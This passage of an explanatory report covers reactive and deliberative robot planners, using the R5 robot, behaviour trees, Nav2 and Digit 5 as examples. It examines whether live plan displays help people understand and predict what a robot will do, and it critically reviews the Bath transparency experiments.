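| 0.25 | Moving, head scanning, obstacle 198 cm ahead | Roam 10 | Roam: drives on |
| 10 | Obstacle 40 cm ahead, corners clear, no heat | Roam 10, Sleep 1 | Roam: steers away |
| 30 | Obstacle 40 cm ahead, another at left corner, no heat | Emergency Avoid 20, Roam 10, Sleep 3 | Emergency Avoid: starts reversing |
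| 60 | Obstacle 45 cm ahead, another at left corner, heat | Detect Human 30, Emergency Avoid 20, Roam 10, Sleep 6 | Detect Human: moves and flashes lights |
| 60.125 | The same, with motor current at 2.6 amps | Protect Motors 50, Detect Human 30, Emergency Avoid 20, Roam 10 | Protect Motors: stops and signals for help |
| 130 | Obstacle 40 cm ahead, corners clear, no heat | Sleep 13, Roam 10 | Sleep: shuts down |

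Moving So Look has control for only one cycle, because it starts the head scan, which makes its own releaser false. At 60.125 seconds, Sleep leaves the list because R5 is confirming a human. Detect Human loses control in the same cycle but keeps its place in its sequence. The sensor readings at 10 and 130 seconds are identical, but R5 steers away the first time and shuts down the second, only because time has passed.

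At 60 seconds R5 has something at its left corner and could back away from it, but it flashes its lights at a possible human instead. It does this because of the order of its drives, and even in a plan with six drives, the designer may not have thought about this combination. While testing R5, Wortham and colleagues found that it occasionally hit an obstacle that it should have avoided. They couldn't easily reproduce the fault, and needed a live log of the plan to see that two drives were interacting.

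### Changing priorities

Instinct can change any drive's priority while the robot is running, as it does when it raises the priority of Sleep. It uses this to respond to conditions that change slowly, inside or outside the robot.

Wortham and colleagues' main example is a drive that sends a robot back to its charging station. This drive normally has medium priority. If only low-priority drives are active, the robot goes to recharge when its battery falls to, say, 50%. If high-priority drives keep it busy, it continues working while the battery drains. At a critical level, say 10%, recharging becomes the highest priority. Wortham and colleagues compare this to a starving animal, which will take risks to eat that it would not take when normally hungry.

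A designer could get much the same effect from two fixed recharging drives, a medium-priority one that applies below 50% battery and a top-priority one that applies below 10%. But a sliding priority can also take values in between, so at 25% the robot might abandon a routine delivery but not an urgent one. If recharging literally had the "highest priority", it would outrank protecting the motors, and the designer of a robot that works near people would presumably reserve the top priority for safety.

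### Latching

A fixed threshold can also make the robot switch repeatedly between behaviours. If it recharges whenever its battery is below 50%, it docks at 49.9%, leaves at 50.1% and soon has to turn back. R5 would have similar trouble with the obstacle at its corner, because reversing a few centimetres clears the corner sensor. Roam would then take over and might drive R5 forward into the same place. Sensor noise makes this worse, since a reading that hovers around the threshold can change the robot's behaviour several times a second.

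The usual solution is latching, also known as hysteresis, which gives a behaviour different thresholds for starting and stopping:

start when charge < 50%

continue until charge > 50% + margin

With a margin of 40 points, the robot starts charging below 50% and stays on the charger until it passes 90%.

Now suppose a nurse calls the robot away when it has reached 70%. When it has finished helping, ordinary latching sends it back to the charger, because 70% is still below 90%. But it has plenty of charge, and other work may be waiting. Instinct's flexible latching lets the designer set a separate margin for a drive that a more urgent one has interrupted. If this second margin is 10 points, the robot returns to the charger only if its battery is below 60%, so at 70% it gets on with other work. Without an interruption, it would have stayed until 90%. (Only the 50% threshold comes from Wortham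 and colleagues.)

### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees do much the same job as POSH plans and are far more common. Game developers invented them to control characters, and roboticists adopted them later. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, describe how they work. At a fixed frequency, the root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick, which passes down through the branches. Each node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running, and "running" means the same as Instinct's "in progress". The nodes at the ends of the branches either test a condition or perform an action. The nodes above them decide where the tick goes next, and two types do most of the work:

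- A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns failure or running. It succeeds only if every child succeeds.
- A fallback node (or selector) also works from left to right, but stops at the first child that returns success or running. It fails only if every child fails.

Colledanchise and Ögren's example is a robot that puts a ball in a bin. A simplified tree for this task has one sequence with five fallbacks under it:

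```
Sequence
    Fallback: ball found?    / find ball
    Fallback: ball close?    / approach ball
    Fallback: ball grasped?  / grasp ball
    Fallback: bin close?     / approach bin
    Fallback: ball in bin?   / drop ball
```

Each fallback checks whether a condition is already true and, if not, runs an action to make it true. While the robot is carrying the ball to the bin, every tick passes through the first three conditions before it reaches "approach bin". If someone takes the ball and puts it on the floor where the robot can see it, "ball close?" returns failure. The next tick goes to "approach ball", and the robot turns round to fetch it.

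This works only if the sequence rechecks its earlier children. When a finished step never needs repeating, for instance, a designer may use a node with memory instead. The names for these two types differ between sources. Colledanchise and Ögren's plain "sequence" rechecks everything at each tick. In *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024), a plain "Sequence" goes straight back to the child that was running, and the type that rechecks is a "ReactiveSequence". If the tree above used that plain "Sequence", the robot could walk all the way to the bin without the ball. Someone who reads a diagram of a robot's tree therefore needs to know which convention its software follows.

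The older alternative is a finite state machine, in which the designer lists the robot's possible states and writes a rule for each switch between them. Trees and state machines can describe the same behaviour, but if every state can follow every other, n states need n(n − 1) rules. R5's six drives would need 30 rules, and adding a seventh would bring the total to 42. In a tree or a POSH plan, the designer only has to add a branch or drive in the right place.

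Behaviour trees differ from POSH mainly in how they set priority. In an ordinary behaviour tree, a node's priority is its position from left to right, whereas an Instinct drive has a priority number that can change while the robot runs. Trees make it easy to try several methods until one succeeds, which was awkward in the original POSH. Instinct borrowed this idea by letting designers group steps of equal priority in a competence and require either all of them or just one to succeed.

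### Putting a deliberative planner on top

A reactive planner can only handle situations that its designer anticipated. It can't work out that a robot with five deliveries should visit the third floor before the second. To address this, at least three groups in the early 1990s independently put a slow deliberative planner above a fast reactive system and connected the two with a middle layer.

Gat explains the three layers by the type of information they store. The controller at the bottom connects sensors to motors and stores almost no information. The sequencer in the middle records what has happened so far and uses this to switch between the controller's behaviours. The deliberator at the top predicts future events, such as the result of taking a certain route. It can take a long time to do this because the lower layers keep the robot safe in the meantime.

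Gat's robot Alfred shows how the controller, sequencer and deliberator work together. At a robot contest in 1993, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It was given a map but not its starting position. The controller followed walls, slowed down near obstacles and stopped before hitting them. The sequencer recorded each turn in the wall. The deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one location fitted, and then planned a route. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor to detect it.

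Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues describe a similar system, called 3T, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*. They imagine a repair robot on a space station whose planner lists the tasks: go to a camera site, attach to it, unload a repaired camera, and detach. The sequencer has a stored routine for each task and picks a method to suit the situation. In another example, a robot docks with a ship by magnet if the hull is magnetic and by gripper if it isn't. Reactive skills then move the robot and signal when they detect that a step is complete.

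Unlike R5, such a robot stores its later steps, but only as broad tasks like "unload the camera". The sequencer and skills determine the details during execution, and the planner may revise the task list if something unexpected happens.

### Which planners do service robots use?

Companies seldom publish their robots' decision-making software, so nobody can say exactly how many service robots use each method. The best evidence comes from software that many companies share, such as Nav2, an open-source mobile-robot navigation system built on the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS). Its developers say that more than 300 companies trust it, but they have an interest in reporting a large number and don't say how many of the robots work among the public.

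Nav2's top-level behaviour tree calls a deliberative route planner as one of its actions. *The Marathon 2* (2020) describes a version in which the tree ticks the route planner once a second and then ticks a controller that steers the robot along the route. If the planner can't find a route, a fallback node clears old obstacles from the robot's map, in case a sensor error put them there. If the smaller remedies fail, the tree tries more drastic ones, which can include backing out of a tight spot. Replanning every second addresses much of the original complaint about delay, but it also means that the route may change while someone is watching the robot. Developers can load a different tree for each run, according to *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), so two robots with the same navigation software may behave quite differently.

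Other companies have also used behaviour trees. Boston Dynamics represents a robot's "missions" as behaviour trees, according to *Mission Service*, part of its developer guide. Jibo, a social robot for the home, ran on them as well. The only uses of Instinct that Wortham and colleagues describe are in R5 and simulated robots, and earlier versions of POSH controlled characters in computer games. Experiments on R5 therefore involve a planner that service robots rarely, if ever, use, but it works on the same principles as the behaviour trees in many of them.

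Researchers have recently begun to use language models for the deliberative part. In *LLM-HBT* (2025), a language model turns a person's instructions into a behaviour tree for a team of robots, which then add new branches when a node fails. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) also gives each physical action in the tree its own learned policy, a neural network trained on data to produce the robot's movements. A model that can interpret images checks conditions, such as whether a strawberry is in the blender, by comparing pictures from before and after the last action. The tree still determines which action comes next, but programmers no longer write the rules for how the robot moves or how it judges whether a step has worked.

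## Does reactive planning make a robot harder to predict?

Reactive planning often makes it harder for a bystander to tell what a robot will do next, even though it makes it fairly easy for a designer to list what the robot may do.

For R5, the designer's list can be complete. At any moment each of its six drives is either eligible to run or not, and Sleep's rising priority can put it anywhere from last to first. When Sleep isn't eligible, the other five drives give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. When Sleep is eligible, each of those combinations counts once for each of Sleep's six places in the order, which adds 6 × 32 = 192. The resulting 224 cases cover every combination of eligible drives and priority order. Many of them can't happen, and a computer could check them all almost instantly.

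The list doesn't include R5's path, because turning "towards the clearer side" leads somewhere different in every room. A bystander sees only the path. Even Wortham and colleagues, who built R5, often couldn't tell from watching it why its plan had gone wrong, so a visitor who has never seen the plan would presumably do worse.

### How a reactive robot surprises people

A reactive robot may drop a task halfway through because something more urgent has come up. Suppose the tea robot is halfway to Ana's table when someone in the next room calls for help. Answering a call has a higher priority than delivering tea, so the robot turns round with the cup still in its gripper. Ana didn't hear the call, so she has no way of knowing why a robot that seemed to be coming to her has turned away. She may be surprised again a few minutes later when the robot comes back and carries on, because the delivery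 drive stores the point it had reached. By then, Ana may be standing in the robot's way.

Hidden internal state can also make the robot behave differently in situations that look the same. For example, R5's Sleep priority rises over time, and with the invented numbers used earlier, it can't exceed Roam's until 100 seconds have passed. Someone who watches for 90 seconds may see R5 steer away from every obstacle, and will reasonably expect it to keep doing so. Watching for longer would help, but R5 doesn't sleep at regular intervals, because it also has to be near an obstacle with no more urgent drive active.

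Another problem arises near a sensor threshold. Suppose a robot slows to a crawl when a person is within one metre, and Ana is standing exactly a metre away. If the robot's distance readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about half of them will be under a metre. If the planner runs eight times a second and the errors are independent, the robot will switch between its two speeds about four times a second, and Ana would probably think it was broken.

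Finally, the same outward action can serve several drives, as when R5 stops either to sleep or to protect its motors.

### Why has the robot stopped?

A small calculation shows how much a person can infer from a stop. The tea robot is carrying a cup and has just stopped within reach of Ana. She wants to know whether its arm is about to move. Suppose that four drives could be in control, and that Ana knows how often each one is in control at this point in a delivery and how likely each is to make the robot stop here. By Bayes' theorem:

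P(drive | stop) = P(drive) × P(stop | drive) ÷ P(stop)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Drive | P(drive) | P(stop given drive) | Product | P(drive given stop) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver Tea | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 40% | The arm extends |
| Avoid People | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 30% | The robot drives on when the way is clear |
| Protect Motors | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 15% | The robot stays still |
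| Save Battery | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 15% | The robot stays still |

The products add up to 0.20, which is P(stop), and dividing each one by 0.20 gives the percentages. Before the stop, Ana could be 80% sure that the robot was delivering her tea. Now she can be only 40% sure, and her best guess about its next movement will probably be wrong.

Looking around helps Ana a little. If she sees that nobody else is near the robot, and she knows that it isn't avoiding her, she can rule out Avoid People. The remaining products add up to 0.14, so the probability of Deliver Tea rises to 0.08 ÷ 0.14, or 57%.

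Now suppose a panel on the robot names the active drive, and it reads "Protect Motors". If the panel is always right, the probability of that drive goes from 15% to 100%, and Ana knows that the arm won't extend while it remains in control. If the panel is right only 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three drives, the probability is:

0.15 × 0.9 ÷ (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.033) ≈ 83%

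The chance that the robot is delivering tea, and about to move its arm, falls from 40% to 8%. So Ana would learn much more from even an imperfect panel than she did from the stop.

But the calculation overstates how well she can predict the robot. A real visitor doesn't know that there are four drives or how often each one runs, and may settle on an explanation that isn't in the plan, such as that the robot is waiting to be thanked. The panel also shows only what is in control now. If the motor current drops, Deliver Tea may take control an eighth of a second later.

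### Reading the plan and checking it

A panel like this is easy to build for a reactive robot because the plan is a fixed, finite structure whose parts already have names. People can also read the plan before the robot runs. In *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), staff at a company that had been using state machines found behaviour trees easier to understand. Seeing the decision logic also helped them identify a task's requirements early. Practitioners thought trees made it easier to discuss a robot with less technical colleagues, although some of those colleagues took time to grasp how ticking works. These people had a diagram and a reason to study it, so the findings support the claim about designers more than claims about bystanders.

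A name in a plan records only what the designer meant a drive to do. R5's Emergency Avoid drive didn't stop it from occasionally hitting things. To find out what a plan really permits, engineers can use model checking. They describe the plan and its surroundings as a set of states, with rules for moving between them. A program then explores every state the model can reach and tests whether a requirement always holds. For the tea robot, one requirement might be:

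always: if the robot is holding a cup and is not at the table, the gripper stays closed

If the requirement can fail, the program produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. For instance, it might find that Protect Motors cuts power to the gripper as well as the wheels, so a jammed wheel makes the robot drop the tea. A designer who reads the drives one at a time could easily miss this.

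*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a project that did this for a personal assistant robot in a laboratory built like a house. The project translated the robot's high-level rules into the input language of a model checker called SPIN. The robot was probably the Care-O-bot listed in the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) as working in a "Robot House".

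Other methods calculate how likely an outcome is. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) models a domestic robot and a person on a grid. The robot must serve the person within a time limit, avoid hitting them, and recharge when its battery falls to a threshold. Because the person's behaviour is hard to predict, the robot can change its top speed and its time limit. The researchers wanted to know how quickly it could serve the person at a given top speed, and how much reserve energy it would need.

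Engineers' checks cover only the version of the plan they checked, and Instinct accepts commands that alter R5's plan while the robot is running. These commands are convenient for debugging but could invalidate an earlier proof. Qu and Veres (2016), in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, offer a partial remedy with algorithms that test in real time whether a robot's rules are consistent and stable. They intend these algorithms to form the basis of checks that run on the robot itself.

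The computation needed for model checking also grows quickly, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Twenty variables can give about a million states, and forty can give about a trillion. A bigger problem for bystanders is that most formal verification in robotics, according to *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, concentrates on the robot's internal structure and leaves out the people around it. Engineers could write requirements with bystanders in mind, for example that the robot never changes task twice within three seconds, or that a warning light comes on before the arm moves. A robot that met these requirements would be easier to predict, even for people who knew nothing about its plan.

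### Prompt responses and latching

Reactive robots have another advantage when the cause of their behaviour is visible. If Ana steps in front of the tea robot and it stops within a fraction of a second, she can see that she made it stop. If it stopped five seconds later, she might connect the stop with something else. She can also test this by stepping aside and watching it move off. After a few trials, she will have worked out a small but accurate rule about the robot without a screen or a manual.

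Latching prevents most of the flipping. Suppose the robot that crawls within a metre of Ana returns to normal speed only when its reading exceeds 1.2 metres. While she stands a metre away, a reading that high requires an error of four standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, that happens about once in 32,000 readings, so the robot speeds up by mistake roughly once an hour instead of twice a second.

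The drawback is some extra hidden state. When Ana is 1.1 metres away, the robot may be crawling or moving normally, depending on whether she was recently closer. Someone who walks in at that moment can't tell which to expect. The tradeoff is still worthwhile because a robot that twitches several times a second is hard for anyone to predict, but smoother behaviour isn't always easier to explain.

### The humanoid that seemed to cower

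A person can see what triggered a robot's reaction and still misunderstand the reaction. One example is Digit 5, the kneeling humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled on 15 September 2026. The company's video clearly shows the trigger, a person coming round a corner. But Tangermann wrote that the robot "cowers in apparent fear", and Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, compared the movement to a show of deep respect. The articles show what the movement looks like to people who don't build robots, but they don't prove that anyone was fooled, because both writers were joking and quoted the company's explanation.

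The company describes it as a safety measure. According to the press release that Pearl quotes, Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an essay written before the launch, explains why cutting the power isn't enough. Digit's third generation introduced an external safety controller, and the robot fell over if it lost communication with the controller. The company later added a controlled stop that finishes before the power goes off.

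When an earlier Digit was the current model, Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the robot has a fixed amount of time to get into a safe state, and might put down its load and drop onto all fours before shutting down. Kneeling near people presumably serves the same purpose.

Mistaking fall prevention for fear matters if it changes what people do. Someone who thinks the robot is frightened might expect it to shrink back if they come closer, or might hold out a hand to reassure it. Someone who knows it is preventing a fall would keep away until it has stood up and moved on. Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, note that people read the motion of robots with many joints as expressive, whether or not anyone intended it to be. A wheeled robot that stopped for the same reason would probably not look frightened.

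Digit 5 can also respond in several ways, and Velagapudi says the choice depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". A worker who sees it step aside in the morning and kneel in the afternoon would need to know what difference its sensors had detected. This makes the robot harder to predict, because what looks like one cause leads to several actions. Prediction was also harder in Ana's kitchen, where several causes led to the same action.

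Agility's Digit 5 gives visual and sound signals when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). These signals could warn someone nearby that a kneeling robot is about to get up.

This case is limited evidence about planners. Digit 5 works in factories and warehouses, so it isn't a service robot, though the company hopes to reach homes eventually. Public descriptions of it cover a safety system that reacts to people, but not how the robot chooses its tasks. Legs can also cause surprises that nobody could predict from the robot's plan. MIT Technology Review reports that an earlier Digit suddenly collapsed onto the concrete floor while moving boxes at a trade fair.

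### Would a deliberative planner be easier to predict?

One clear advantage of a deliberative planner is that it can announce a whole plan. Before setting off, the tea robot could tell Ana that it will fetch the cup, bring it to the table and then go to its charger. With a reactive planner, a designer would have to write a separate program that simulates the plan to get even a rough forecast of the next few steps.

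The announcement can become wrong when the robot replans. Suppose the robot replans once a second and each time has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of changing something it told Ana. The chance that the announcement is still correct after 30 seconds is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Replanning less often would make announcements more reliable, but the robot would respond more slowly to a chair that someone has just moved. A robot that replans several times a second may surprise people in much the same way as a reactive one.

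A robot's best plan is also not always the one people expect. The experiment in *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) used tasks such as bringing coffee to a room, in which the person and the robot had different models of the situation. The robot therefore had to choose between a plan that made sense to the person and a more efficient one that didn't.

A deliberative planner compares whole plans, so it can consider predictability when choosing one. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) tested a planner that picks a plan whose first action lets people infer the rest. Fourteen people worked with a mobile robot on a task that required jamming a series of targets in the right order, and they preferred the predictable planner to one that chose the optimal plan. A reactive planner never compares sequences of actions, so it can't weigh predictability against optimality while it runs. Its designer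 has to build in predictable behaviour beforehand.

It is also harder to display how a deliberative planner reached its decision, because it may have considered thousands of alternatives to find a single route. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, built a tool that shows these searches for drone routes, and found that extracting all the search trees (the branching records of the paths an algorithm has tried) could slow the algorithms down significantly. R5 can report every event in its plan over wifi and still run 20 cycles a second, when it normally needs only eight. A reactive planner has much less to display, though the comparison is uneven because finding a drone's route takes far more computation than choosing between six drives.

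Showing more of the search improved people's understanding in Zou's user study, but not steadily. When an algorithm did something unexpected and the extra information didn't explain it, people could end up more confused than without it. Zou also found signs that people understood algorithms that try random points more easily than algorithms that search a grid or network methodically, even though the randomness makes their behaviour hard to predict. So people can understand how a planner works without being able to predict what it will do, much as they can with a reactive robot whose plan they can read.

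Whether a reactive planner makes a robot harder to predict than a deliberative one probably depends on how far ahead a person needs to look. A reactive planner responds quickly and consistently to where Ana is, which is what she needs to avoid a collision in the next second. But if she is deciding whether to put the kettle on again, she needs to know what the robot will be doing in five minutes, and she can only learn that from a plan that extends that far. Many robots have both kinds of planner, so she may also need to know which one is producing the behaviour she sees.

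### What experiments have compared

This answer rests on analysis because there seems to be no published experiment that changes only the planner and asks bystanders to predict what the robot will do next. The closest studies each change something else.

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) comes closest to comparing rare and frequent replanning. People worked with three robots in turn. One never changed its plan whatever the person did, another changed it only after the person had reached a goal, and the third tried to anticipate the person's next goal and adapted early. Anticipating people's goals improved both how well the teams did and how people rated them. But the study was about how well the robot could predict the person, while the question here is how well people can predict the robot.

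In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked remotely with a robot that either could or couldn't plan, and were generally more satisfied when it could. The researchers also asked how well participants understood the robot's actions. They suggest that an action may have been informative in itself because the person would probably have chosen the same one. That explanation depends on the person and the robot sharing a goal, because a passer-by who doesn't know what the robot is for couldn't work out what they would have done in its place.

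The word "reactive" causes some confusion in this literature. In *Goal Inference*, it refers to the robot that waited for the person to reach a goal. *Exploring interactive capabilities for home robots via medium fidelity prototyping* (Cooney, Pashami and colleagues, 2017) uses it for robots that respond to a person, such as one that looks up and lights its eyes green when it senses someone's breath. Neither use refers to how the robot chooses between drives.

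*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) offers a little evidence in favour of reactive control. Participants had to keep a small robot from rolling off a table. In one condition it reacted to its sensors in a fixed way, and in the other it kept adapting to explore what its sensors could detect. Some participants preferred the reactive robot because its pattern was predictable and stable. It also scored higher for perceived intelligence, which surprised the researchers. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the reactive robot went near the open edge less often and so was easier to look after. The other robot also had no goal besides exploring, so the result favours fixed over changing behaviour but doesn't show how reactive planning compares with deliberative planning.

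## Do people understand a robot better when they can see or hear its plan running?

People understand a robot noticeably better when they can see its plan running, though they still get a lot wrong, according to two experiments on R5 by researchers at the University of Bath. A spoken commentary seems to help about as much as a display, but it also makes people much more confident, and confidence is a poor guide to how much they have understood.

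### From the planner to the screen

Instinct, the planner that controls R5, produces a plan trace, a live record of the parts of the plan that are active. Whenever the planner uses an element of the plan, it calls a monitoring routine, with separate calls to report that the element has run, succeeded, failed, met an error or read a sensor, or is still in progress. R5 adds the time in milliseconds to each event and sends it over wifi as a line of text to a laptop, which keeps a log.

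A second program, ABOD3, displays the log visually. It draws the plan as a tree, with the drives near the root, and lights up each element as the planner uses it. An element glows more brightly the more often the planner has used it recently, then fades over a period that the user can set (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, *Robots That Make Sense*, 2019).

The slow fade matters because a drive such as Moving So Look may have control for only an eighth of a second, and a label that lit up so briefly would be easy to miss. The glow also helps developers find faults. If two parts of a plan keep triggering and cancelling each other, both stay bright, whereas someone watching the robot would see only dithering. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Robot transparency*, present live displays as a tool for designers as well as users for similar reasons.

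For the experiments, the researchers hid most of the tree and showed mainly the six drives, with their names. They didn't explain to anyone how to read it.

The highlights in a display like this come from the planner's own events, so it is less likely than a separately written explanation to show the wrong cause, such as a chair when the real problem was a slipping grip. But a person chose the labels, and a label may not describe everything that triggers it. For example, "Detect Human" could also light up for a large dog.

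### The video and the science centre

For the first experiment, Wortham and colleagues filmed R5 driving around a pen containing various objects while a researcher interacted with the robot. The film lasted about five minutes and combined views from both ends of the pen with one from a camera on the robot. Of the 45 participants, 22 watched the film alone and 23 watched it with a synchronised ABOD3 display. The researchers had matched the two groups, giving priority to the number of programmers and the balance of men and women.

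Participants then answered a questionnaire. In four questions, they had to explain in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person in the film was doing. One researcher marked every answer, giving 0 if it was wrong or missing, 1 if partly right and 2 if right. The researcher didn't know who had written an answer or which film they had seen.

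The question about stopping referred to the long pauses when R5 sleeps, but some people thought it meant the short ones when the robot scans its surroundings. Only one person who had seen the display identified the sleep, although the Sleep drive lit up each time. The researchers dropped the question, so the maximum score was 6. People who had watched only the robot scored 1.86 on average, compared with 3.39 for people who had also seen the display.

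The second experiment took place over three days at the At-Bristol science centre, where R5 ran in a pen as an exhibit. Visitors watched it for at least three minutes, then filled in much the same questionnaire on paper. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the live display during some periods and was off during others. Among the 55 adults, the average score was 1.89 with the monitor off and 3.52 with it on.

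| | Video, no display | Video, display | Science centre, no display | Science centre, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of account (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence rating (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

If the display had no effect, accuracy gaps as large as these would turn up about 0.7% of the time in the first experiment and 0.1% in the second. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of scores within a group gives an effect size of about 0.86 for the video and 0.92 for the science centre. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an early report on the video study, gives an effect size of 0.53. That figure matches the standard error of the gap, so the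 paper probably reports the wrong number, which makes the result look weaker than it was.

Many people who saw the display, including some with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, still had very odd ideas about R5. One thought it might be making a 3D map, and at one stage expected it "to throw something into the bucket". Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. A third wondered if it was trying to locate an abstract picture and work out how to show the whole of it. A fourth said it was gathering information about the layout of the room, which is closer because R5 does scan its surroundings, though none of its drives involves making a map.

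Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model make up a plausible story from what they can see and what they already know about robots. In this case, they would have seen a bucket in the pen and assumed the robot wanted to do something with it. The display should have corrected this, since none of the drives refers to buckets, but perhaps some people hardly looked at it or couldn't connect the labels with what the robot was doing.

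The scores fit that explanation. In both experiments, the standard deviation was 2.1 among people who had seen the display and 1.4 among those who hadn't. The display seems to have helped some people a lot and others hardly at all, so an average of 3.4 or 3.5 may not describe many of them well.

### How good is the evidence?

The biggest problem is that the display contained some of the answers. Anyone who saw "Detect Human" light up whenever R5 flashed its lights could work out what the robot was for and why the lights flashed. Visitors at the science centre could keep watching the monitor while they filled in the questionnaire, so they could copy answers from it.

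A visitor who reads on a screen that the robot is looking for people has learned something true, which is the screen's purpose. But a good score doesn't show that the visitor understood how the drives compete for control or could predict what R5 would do next. Neither experiment included a group who saw the names of the drives without the live highlighting, so a printed sign listing six drives, which would cost much less than a wifi feed and a monitor, might have worked just as well.

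The marking could also have been stronger. Using one marker kept the standard consistent but left no way to measure how far a second marker would have agreed. The marker may sometimes have been able to guess which group an answer came from, because an answer that used the exact name of a drive must have come from someone who had seen it. With only three possible marks for each answer, the scores can't show small differences in understanding. Wortham and colleagues chose this coarse scale because they were looking for a large effect.

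At the science centre, people's groups depended on when they arrived, and visitors on a quiet morning may differ from those on a busy afternoon. People who saw the display were 40 years old on average, compared with 48 for the others, and nine of the 27 had a science or engineering degree, compared with five of the 28 who didn't see it. The imbalance in degrees can't explain the whole result, because even if a degree were worth all six points, it would account for only about 0.9 of the 1.63 points between the groups. The video study had better-matched groups and found almost the same gap, so differences between visitors probably didn't produce most of the gap at the science centre.

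Two of the published figures for the science centre are inconsistent. Wortham and colleagues reworded the question about stopping to ask why R5 stopped "when all its lights go out". Six people answered it correctly, so the researchers put it back into the analysis. Four questions worth two marks each should give a maximum of 8, but the table of results still lists the scale as 0 to 6.

Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), reports that accuracy never exceeded 59% in any of the experiments. A score of 3.52 is 59% of 6 but only 44% of 8, so Wortham probably treated the scores as marks out of 6, perhaps after rescaling them. If the maximum was really 8, the display still helped, but people understood less than the 59% suggests.

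The other discrepancy is harmless. The paper reports 55 degrees of freedom for the comparison, but two groups totalling 55 people should give 53. Recalculating the test from the published averages and standard deviations gives almost exactly the published result, so this looks like a reporting error.

It's less clear how far the results apply to other robots. R5 has six drives, which fit easily on a screen. A hospital robot's behaviour tree may have hundreds of nodes, and someone would have to decide which ones to show. R5's observers could also sit and watch for several minutes with nothing else to do, while someone who meets a delivery robot on a pavement has a few seconds and is usually on their way somewhere.

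### Does a visible plan make a robot seem more alive?

Wortham and colleagues had expected people who could see the plan to be less inclined to describe R5 in human terms. This was reasonable, because a diagram of priorities lighting up in turn looks mechanical.

In the video study, 65% of the people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Wortham and colleagues suggest that most people assume getting around a room is easy, and were surprised by how many steps R5 went through to do it. The display didn't make R5 seem significantly more intelligent, perhaps because people reserve that word for conscious decisions.

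But this is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was much smaller at the science centre. Across the two experiments, 21 of the 50 people without the display and 30 of the 50 with it believed the robot was thinking. Chance could plausibly produce a difference of that size. The answer also depends on what people mean by "thinking". If it means choosing between actions according to priorities, yes was a reasonable answer.

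Rotsidis and colleagues later put the display on an Android phone, in an app called ABOD3-AR. The user points the phone's camera at R5 and draws a rectangle around it. The app tracks the robot and shows the plan beside it on the screen, with each drive's priority number next to its name. Tapping a drive shows the elements beneath it. Users no longer need a monitor, but a passer-by would still have to know about the app and install it before the robot left.

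The researchers tested the app with 45 people in a public space at the University of Bath. Each person watched R5 for at least three minutes, with or without the app, and then rated it from 1 to 5 on scales such as "dead" to "alive". People with the app found R5 more alive (3.27 against 2.39), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on the other eight scales, including intelligence.

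The paper contradicts itself about which group had the app. According to the description of the method, Group 1 had it, but according to the discussion of the results, it was Group 2, which had the higher ratings. The second version is probably right, since the whole discussion depends on it, but if the first is right, the app made R5 seem less alive.

The study also doesn't answer its main question. The researchers hypothesised that people with the app would form more accurate mental models, but they report only ratings of what the robot seemed like, with no test of accuracy. They still conclude that people adjusted their mental models, although a person can find a robot livelier and friendlier without knowing any more about what it does.

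R5 has visible wires, so few people would mistake it for a living thing, but a humanoid could be different. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which people interacted with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The study examined whether displaying Pepper's goals and behaviour affected how intelligent, humanlike and capable of acting for itself people thought the robot was. The preliminary finding is that people may attribute more agency to a robot that displays its goals.

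This may happen because people use the word "goal" about each other, so a robot with a list of goals on its chest may seem more like someone with intentions. If a larger study confirms the finding, it might be better for designers to label a drive "heat sensor triggered" than "looking for you", although fewer people would understand the first label.

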